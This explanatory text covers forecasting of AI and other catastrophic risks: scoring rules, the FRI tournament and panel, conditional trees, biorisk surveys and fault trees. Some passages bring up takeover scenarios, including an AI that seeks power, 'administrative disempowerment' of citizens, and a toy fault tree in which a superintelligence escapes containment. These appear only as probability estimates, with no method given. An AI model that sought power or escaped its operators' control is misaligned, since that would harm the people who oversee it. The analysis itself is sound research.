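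FRI hadn't tried this test on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. One FRI employee expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect several thousand times smaller could matter, since a hundredfold reduction would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%. Until someone runs the test, officials shouldn't treat the median extinction forecasts as accurate to the nearest percentage point.

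### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is clear. The most common one takes the squared error,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Another common rule is the logarithmic penalty, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better under both.

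The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports some number r. Her expected penalty is

0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r²

which is smallest when r is 0.3, her real opinion. If the rule used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r. She would then do best by reporting zero, and the organiser would never learn that she thought the event had a 30% chance. The logarithmic penalty also rewards honesty.

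In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

| Forecast | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| An imaginary forecaster, 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.2 |

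Both groups did badly, though the experts did slightly better. The third row shows why the choice of scoring rule matters for catastrophes. A squared error can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who had said 1 in 10,000 would score almost the same as the superforecasters, although her probability was 230 times lower. The logarithmic penalty separates them clearly, but it is infinite for anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, and one such answer ruins an average.

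If no AI had reached the gold standard by then, the superforecasters would have had a squared error of 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074, both excellent scores. A forecaster who gives every unusual event a very low probability will score very well until one happens. This is a serious weakness of squared error as a way to identify who is good at predicting disasters.

### How the forecasts turned out

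By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four questions about AI. The first three concern tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

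| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four outcomes all reflect this faster progress, so they are far from independent. If they were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

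On green technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI too, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

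Over all 38 questions, the groups in the tournament were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Members of the public did much worse, scoring on average 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the bottom 3% of participants would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI says the formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. That explanation is reasonable, but a ministry should still ask anyone who sells it expert forecasts how they compare with extending the existing trend, although this check doesn't work for events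 that have no trend.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it was also more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Pooling forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose three people predict that hydrogen will cost $3, $6 and $11, and the true price is $7.50. Their errors average about $3.20, but the middle forecast is off by only $1.50. If they had predicted $3, $4 and $5, the average error and the middle forecast's error would both be $3.50, so pooling wouldn't have helped. The tournament's AI questions look more like the second case, since both groups erred on the same side, and adding more forecasters of the same kind wouldn't have corrected that.

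### Does a good record make someone right about 2100?

FRI found that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The best short-term forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so the results give an official little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

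Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 to expect inconclusive results, because participants who disagreed greatly about AI risk had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years. If a worried and an unworried forecaster both say that a test score will reach 60%, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100. The results so far therefore don't show that skill is irrelevant in the long run. FRI can compare the forecasters again in 2030, when more of the questions come due, including some about the economy, such as how many people in OECD countries are in work.

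For questions that run past 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for scoring against outcomes. Forecasters also predict what the other participants will say, and those who come closest get the best scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for the method where the truth will arrive too late to be useful. The reasoning is that a person who understands the arguments on all sides should be able to predict what others will conclude, and that a forecaster who expects skilled people to come close to the truth has a reason to look for it herself.

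Tournament participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The median was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters.

There is also reason to doubt that these scores measure insight into AI. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they may just know their friends' opinions. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy over short periods, but nobody has shown that the link holds over decades. Without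 such evidence, a low estimate from a high scorer deserves only slightly more weight than anyone else's.

### A panel that answers every month

Forecasting in the tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts record opinions from before most people had used a chatbot.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to try to keep expert forecasts current. It surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and the panel is due to run for three years. The launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up the panel. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society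 by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

A regular panel has two advantages over a single tournament. Some of its questions can be resolved within months, so FRI can find out fairly soon who is wrong and in which direction. FRI can also ask largely the same people the same question again to see whether they have changed their minds. It first did this in the panel's eighth survey, published in June 2026, which repeated a question from summer 2025.

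The June survey also produced the experts' median date of 2050 for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set a demanding standard, requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The panel is again the judge, but this question asks for a probability instead of a share of votes, so the answer is easier to interpret. The 2050 date assumes that such a system arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, FRI reports a median of 2047 for superforecasters.

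In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. By 2026, they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. The definitions and the people differed between the two comparisons, so the reversal is only weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. It does suggest that officials shouldn't assume superforecasters will always expect advanced AI later than experts do.

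The fourth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel covered AI's use in AI research, particularly the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own development until capabilities grow explosively. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports the answers, FRI argues that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

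Survey organisers rarely say this about their own headline figures, but the record supports the statement. Experts in the tournament underestimated AI progress on all four AI questions. A minister planning around the panel's median forecast for the next set of test scores should probably assume that the true figure will be higher.

A policymaker shouldn't apply the same correction for caution to all the panel's forecasts. FRI's evidence comes from benchmarks, where AI has done better than on messier work. Experts who are too cautious about a mathematics test may be about right, or even too bold, about how many accountants will lose their jobs. In green technology, the readiness to expect rapid change that had helped the experts' AI forecasts led to large errors on hydrogen. FRI can check whether the experts are also too cautious about jobs and the wider economy as the panel's questions on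 those subjects are resolved.

### The OECD's experiment with Hypermind

Governments have also tried this method on AI risk. The OECD's foresight staff designed a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind and described it to the Expert Group on AI Futures on 25 June 2024. The staff wanted probabilities for the future benefits and risks that the group had already identified, and planned to compare the experts' answers with those of superforecasters. Group members were to receive invitations in July.

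The plan would have added the probabilities missing from the OECD's earlier survey. It also faced the difficulty that FRI had spent six months on, which was defining events precisely enough to forecast. Most of the group's items were broad phrases such as "invasive surveillance", and the staff wanted "high-level" forecasts. Before a probability could mean much, someone would have had to decide what counts as invasive, how many countries it must occur in and by what date.

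The method was new to the OECD, which called the exercise an experiment to find out whether the method could help with AI governance. The OECD does not appear to have published any results. The exercise may have produced too few answers, answers too scattered to be useful, or results that the OECD shared only with its members. Any of these outcomes would have been worth publishing, because other governments considering the method could have learned from it.

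## Breaking a long-term risk into smaller questions

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Even the outcome in 2100 would be little help in judging which estimate was better, because both groups expect humanity to survive. Researchers therefore look for questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers should change the long-term estimate. For example, an expert might say that a certain kind of accident before 2030 would double her estimate. Officials would then know what to watch for, and if such an accident happened, someone could ask whether she had changed her estimate as she predicted.

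Her statement is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens or if a government adopts a policy.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular warning signal will appear by 2030, and that the risk would be 30% if it did. These three numbers fix a fourth, the risk if the signal doesn't appear. Her overall estimate has to be the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

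0.10 = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × x

so x is 0.05, or 5%. If she says that the absence of the signal would leave her at 10%, she has contradicted herself.

Entropy, measured in bits, is a standard way to express how uncertain she is. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At 10% she has 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If the signal appears she will have 0.881 bits, and if it doesn't she will have 0.286. Her expected uncertainty once she knows the answer is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286, or 0.405 bits. The question should therefore remove about 0.064 of the 0.469 bits, or 13.6%.

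The signal itself would make her less certain, because 30% is closer to a coin toss than 10% is. She would still have learned something important. For this reason it helps to measure how far each answer would move her, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a move from probability p to probability q, this is

q log2(q/p) + (1 − q) log2((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It comes to 0.22 bits if the signal appears and 0.024 if it doesn't, and the average weighted by their chances is also 0.064. *Conditional Trees*, a study by FRI (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), uses this measure and reports it as a percentage of the maximum, so the example would score 13.6%. The percentage allows a fair comparison between people, because someone who starts at one in a million has very little uncertainty to remove, and even an excellent question would score few bits for her.

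The "value of information" here measures how much an answer would change a belief, which may or may not change a decision. Suppose a minister puts the risk at 10%, and the answer to a smaller question would move her estimate to either 5% or 30%. If she will pay for a large safety programme only when the risk is above 20%, the answer decides whether she pays. A colleague with the same estimates who would pay at anything above 3% will pay either way, so the answer is worth nothing to him, although it removes just as much uncertainty.

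### An hour with each expert

FRI ran the study between May 2022 and October 2023. Its staff interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee chose the best event and estimated the probability of extinction if that event happened. They then repeated the exercise for two later dates.

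The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each node is an event and each branch shows how much that event would shift the final probability. Most people understood the idea in about ten minutes. McCaslin and colleagues offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Interviewees could only include events they thought were at least 10% likely. Without this minimum, they would have filled their trees with spectacular disasters that almost certainly won't happen, and a question that will almost certainly resolve as "no" provides little information. Even with the minimum, interviewees tended to favor spectacular, unlikely events.

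Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with full resolution rules. One question, about what the team calls administrative disempowerment, resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

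Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The staff used those quick answers, and colleagues' guesses at the answers of worried experts, to pick a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts each rated a few of them. For some of the questions, the table shows how much of each group's uncertainty about extinction the answer would be expected to remove.

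| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high, and the signs on safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
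| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with humans (from a forecasting website) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters' best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty. It is also a poor early warning because it concerns a million deaths, and a government would need to act before then. Events close to the final disaster will usually be the most informative, so choosing questions by this score alone will tend to favor late ones. The question on administrative disempowerment scored lower but resolves by 2030, and both groups ranked it first among the questions with that date.

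The question about aligned AI (AI that does what its designers intend) would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. If no capable and aligned system exists by 2070, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise by about half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. This is probably because an expert who expects powerful AI well before 2070 would take the result as a sign that nobody had learned to control such AI, while a superforecaster may take it as a sign that nobody had built any.

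### Doubts about the rankings

The study's main claim is that the interviews produced better questions than forecasting websites do. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two of those sites. The website questions are a weak comparison, because people on those sites choose questions they find interesting and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The administrative disempowerment question alone accounted for about two-fifths of the interview questions' total score, and McCaslin and colleagues say that one person's strongly positive opinion raised its score. The comparison also used only the superforecasters' ratings. Experts scored the website question about parity with humans higher than all but two of the other questions they saw.

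Averages over so few people can also mislead by combining estimates that no single person could consistently hold. On average, the superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. If one person held both views, the risk of extinction following disempowerment would be more than twice her total risk of extinction (0.16 × 13.4 ≈ 2.1), which is impossible. The high average multiplier must come largely from people who thought disempowerment very unlikely.

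When seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk under every combination of four top questions, their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. Two of them had changed their minds, one from 1% to 4.2%. The group would multiply its estimate by 10.7 if all four bad events happened and cut it by about 70% if none did. These multipliers are useful for describing how seven people think, but a ministry shouldn't put them in a risk model.

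The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, not whether any of these events really foreshadows extinction. People may be wrong about that connection, or may find reasons to keep their views when the time comes. FRI proposes to check for the second problem from 2030, as the questions resolve.

### Question clusters and the scenarios they track

Scenario writers face a similar problem, because nobody can directly observe whether the world is heading for "Take-Off" or "Slow Burn". Philip Tetlock, FRI's chief scientist, proposed clusters of short-term questions that each have a clear answer and together bear on a larger debate. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried out a simplified version in *Future Indices*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

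Three scenarios for 2025 differ in the level of tension between the United States and China and in the fortunes of the American AI industry. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, both rise. In Virtually Integrated, the industry booms and tension falls, helped by a remote, global workforce. In Domestic & Securitized, tension rises while the industry declines and comes to rely on defence money.

They broke each scenario into predictors, which are trends that should come before it, and found measurable quantities for each one. For tension with China, they used trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese workers, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had signed up to forecast such quantities on a website called Foretell.

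For each quantity, the team compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval

The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 towards more tension. This division keeps normal variation in a volatile series from counting as a large departure. The average departure across the four measures of tension was 0.6.

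Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. They did not combine the predictors into one score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors in how they had chosen and weighted them. Their figures support that decision. During the pandemic, the crowd expected advertised jobs for remote software engineers to exceed the trend by 5.2 intervals, while no other predictor differed from its trend by more than 0.6. A simple average, with signs reversed where a scenario needs the opposite trend, gives Virtually Integrated 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. One unusual labour market would therefore have ranked Virtually Integrated first, although it assumes friendly US–China relations. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and tension between the two countries was high.

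An analyst who uses a cluster therefore has to decide which signs matter most, and the crowd can't do that for her. But she gets early notice when a trend she had taken for granted begins to change. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis*, which covers the first 16 questions of this kind to resolve, says early results suggest crowds might be good at spotting such changes. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme to support US government decisions.

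### Canaries for advanced AI

*Artificial Canaries*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposed a related method for AI itself. Coal miners once took canaries underground because the birds succumbed to bad air before people did. The equivalent warning sign for AI might be a technical advance that makes many others possible. To find such advances, experts list milestones and draw arrows from each one to those it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary.

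Suppose experts agree that AI agents can't run a business, manage a research project or carry out a long cyberattack because they lose track of what they have done. Better memory would then be a canary, or early warning sign, for all three. An agency could follow progress on memory instead of waiting for the first automated attack, and decide beforehand that a certain result would trigger a review.

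A list of impressive feats is much less useful than a map of this kind. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three canaries, or warning signs, for human-level AI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots have since met the last of these, but an official who had only the list wouldn't know whether this was a step towards human-level AI or whether engineers had found a method that doesn't lead to other advances. The arrows on a map at least show its makers' view on that, which other experts can challenge.

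These diagrams still reflect the opinions of the people who drew them. Deep learning has produced abilities in an order that few people foresaw, so the absence of an expected warning sign is only weak reassurance.

### A forecast that compares policies

Conditional forecasts are most useful to a government when it can bring about the condition. For example, in a study of biological risk, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again under various assumptions about what large language models can do and what safeguards exist against their misuse.

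The experts' medians below come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

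Under the safeguards, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals), and the law requires firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Experts were also asked about a rule that the most capable models must stay proprietary, so nobody can download one and remove its protections.

The last two rows of the table make the same assumption about AI, so comparing them shows the effect of the safeguards. The safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Because the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. A health minister can compare that figure with the cost of screening.

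A policymaker using a conditional forecast should check what the forecasters meant by "if". A government might pass a screening law because the police had just caught someone ordering parts of a dangerous virus. The law's passage would then be a sign of higher risk, and an honest conditional forecast would make the law look less effective than it is. An organiser can avoid this by telling forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy for no particular reason and that everything else stays the same.

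The condition about virologists was met almost at once. Most participants had expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for an organisation that approached them in August 2025. The median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% or so that the experts' earlier conditional forecast would seem to imply, even though the definition was wider and included any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result or believed it. Even so, the survey is a reason not to assume that forecasters will update as their conditional forecasts imply.

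### When a nearer question got an answer

The organisation was Active Site, a non-profit running a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial's 153 participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks also involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

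The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%. The groups were roughly equal in size, so about five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group. With numbers this small, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is evidence against the large benefit that most forecasters expected. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

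Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a demanding written test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Anyone who predicts the risk of an epidemic directly from test scores leaves out the second question, which most of these forecasters got wrong.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after they had seen the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat in 2026 with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with only 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate was 0.7%. A government now knows which experiment to fund and roughly how experts expect to react to the result. It should also fund repeats, because a result for models from mid-2025 goes out of date quickly.

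### Fault trees and other pathway models

A pathway model is a diagram of the steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability for each step. Every step is meant to help cause the harm, unlike in a conditional tree. For their conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues accepted any event that would change a forecaster's mind, even one that was only a symptom.

Engineers have drawn such diagrams for nuclear reactors for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two kinds. An event tree starts from something that has gone wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

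*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, applies the fault tree to AI that far surpasses people in every respect. It focuses on systems that reach that level by improving themselves, and includes points at which people could intervene.

A much simpler tree shows how the gates work. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: someone builds a superintelligence (50%), its goals are unsafe (30%) and containment fails. Containment fails if the system escapes (20%) or its operators release it (30%). If those two events are independent, the chance that containment fails is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.44, or about 6.6%.

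These numbers are all invented, but the structure shows why reducing the chance of some steps lowers the total risk more than reducing others. Halving the chance of unsafe goals halves the total, to 3.3%, because that step sits under an AND gate. Halving the chance of escape only lowers the total to about 5.6%, because the operators may still let the system out. A developer that spends its whole budget on preventing escape would therefore leave the risk from its own staff unaddressed.

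### One model with numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how often the authorities or some practical obstacle would stop them
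- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He drew on past cases, interviews, survey data and comparisons with other rare crimes. Without further help from AI, he put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He then supposed that AI could coach people through laboratory work and planning an attack. In this case, the share of science graduates able to make a virus rises from 1% to 11%. The share of them willing to try doubles, though it stays below one in ten million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

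Under these parameters, biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience become only twice as dangerous as a group, because a fifth of them could already do the work, while science graduates become 22 times as dangerous. This points towards safeguards such as screening DNA orders, which target the large number of people with some training, rather than closer checks on a few professionals.

His 90% range for the annual chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the extra help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Each range spans a factor of at least 70, while AI is estimated to multiply the chance by seven. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. People tend to stay near an author's numbers when they have just read them, so this agreement supports his estimates less than independent forecasts would.

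Other researchers have begun to model cyberattacks in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from various kinds of attack with and without AI. It links the steps in a network of conditional probabilities and compares people's estimates with those of language models.

### How errors multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a pathway also compounds their uncertainty. If a pathway has four steps, and experts can say only that each has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the product could be anywhere from 0.2⁴ (0.16%) to 0.6⁴ (about 13%). Each step is uncertain by a factor of three, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 81. A government might ignore a 0.16% risk but would be unlikely to ignore a 13% risk.

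All four steps are unlikely to lie at the same end of their ranges by chance. If the errors are independent, and any value in each range is equally likely, the product falls between roughly 0.8% and 6% nine times out of ten. Analysts get figures like these by drawing thousands of random values for each step, as Righetti did. But a single pessimist may estimate all four steps, and her errors would then be in the same direction. The wider range is the right one to use whenever the numbers come from one person or one circle of friends.

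Splitting a forecast into more steps can also make the final probability too low, because people are reluctant to say that anything is 99% certain. If an analyst splits a story into ten steps and gives each 80%, the product is about 11%, and she could lower it further just by splitting the steps again. When a long chain gives a very small probability, readers should check whether the reasoning behind each step supports it or whether it is small only because there are so many steps.

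### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, which analysts often forget. For example, if two safeguards each let through 10% of attackers and fail independently, 1% of attackers get past both. Now suppose that nine attackers in ten are amateurs, who beat each safeguard 2% of the time, and the tenth is an expert, who beats each one 82% of the time. Each safeguard still lets through 10% overall, but about 6.8% of attackers get past both, because an attacker who beats the first is probably an expert and so is likely to beat the second.

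Better estimates can't fix some kinds of dependence between events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Causes can also form a loop, as when rivals keep cutting their safety tests in response to each other. A fault tree can't represent loops, so it suits the theft of a model or a biological attack better than an arms race. Chin maps pathways without assigning them probabilities, which is reasonable for risks that involve loops.

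### Pathways nobody drew

A model also leaves out every route to disaster that its author didn't think of or didn't have time to include. Righetti's model covers lone attackers who cause epidemics, and he says that anthrax and attacks by states need separate analysis. Even within that scope, assuming that AI also helps attackers discover new viruses raises expected deaths from 14,000 a year to 50,000.

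If the probabilities in a model are right but it leaves out some routes to harm, its total is a minimum for the wider risk. An official would therefore be wrong to read "1% a year" as the whole biological risk from AI. The missing routes matter less when she is comparing safeguards, provided that the safeguards affect those routes in much the same way as the ones in the model. DNA screening would hinder some state programmes as well as lone attackers, but a state with its own equipment could avoid it entirely.

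### What a model is for

The best defence of these models is Righetti's argument that a quantitative approach can bring out the premises on which experts disagree, which matters more than the final number. Two experts whose estimates are 0.1% and 2% can argue for a long time without learning why they differ. Once both have estimated the same six parameters, they may find that they disagree only about how many graduates could make a virus with AI's help. A trial like Active Site's provides direct evidence on that question. Righetti defined his threshold for laboratory coaching as an additional 10% of science graduates succeeding in making influenza virus in such a trial. The 2025 trial used simpler tasks and less qualified people, but it produced nothing close to that increase.

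McCaslin and colleagues also define a question's "value of discrimination" as the amount by which two people expect its answer to reduce their disagreement. It is negative when they expect the answer to push them further apart.

The defence fails if the experts disagree a little about every parameter, because no single study would then resolve their disagreement. It also fails if they disagree about something that nobody can measure, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic. No ethical trial could count them, and there are too few past attacks on record to settle the question. Forecasters can still test how much that number affects the result. In Righetti's model, the annual risk is directly proportional to the share of people who would try, so two experts whose estimates of that share differ tenfold will also differ tenfold on the risk, however many laboratory trials a government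 pays for.

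## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can guide policy

Many estimates of catastrophic risk depend on quantities that nobody can measure, and some researchers think governments shouldn't use these estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't mind such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for companies, but they object when a state uses them to limit what people may do.

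### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they can do. A ban on open-weight AI models, for example, takes something away from people who wanted to use or sell them. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds. If a government's reason for a ban is a probability, someone has to explain where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

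One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

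Another way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of impacts. It also doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

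A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to support her forecast can point to her record. But if someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would persuade few people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as different from the questions on which forecasters have earned their reputations.

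Some critics conclude that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are guesses and can't justify costly or restrictive policies. The spread of answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament supports this view. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the chart of results. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

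### Accuracy on common events and on rare ones

Even a forecaster with a long and varied record could be badly wrong about rare events without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about 100 million forecasts before F was 95% sure to have the better logarithmic score. If the score used squared errors instead, each would need to make about a trillion.

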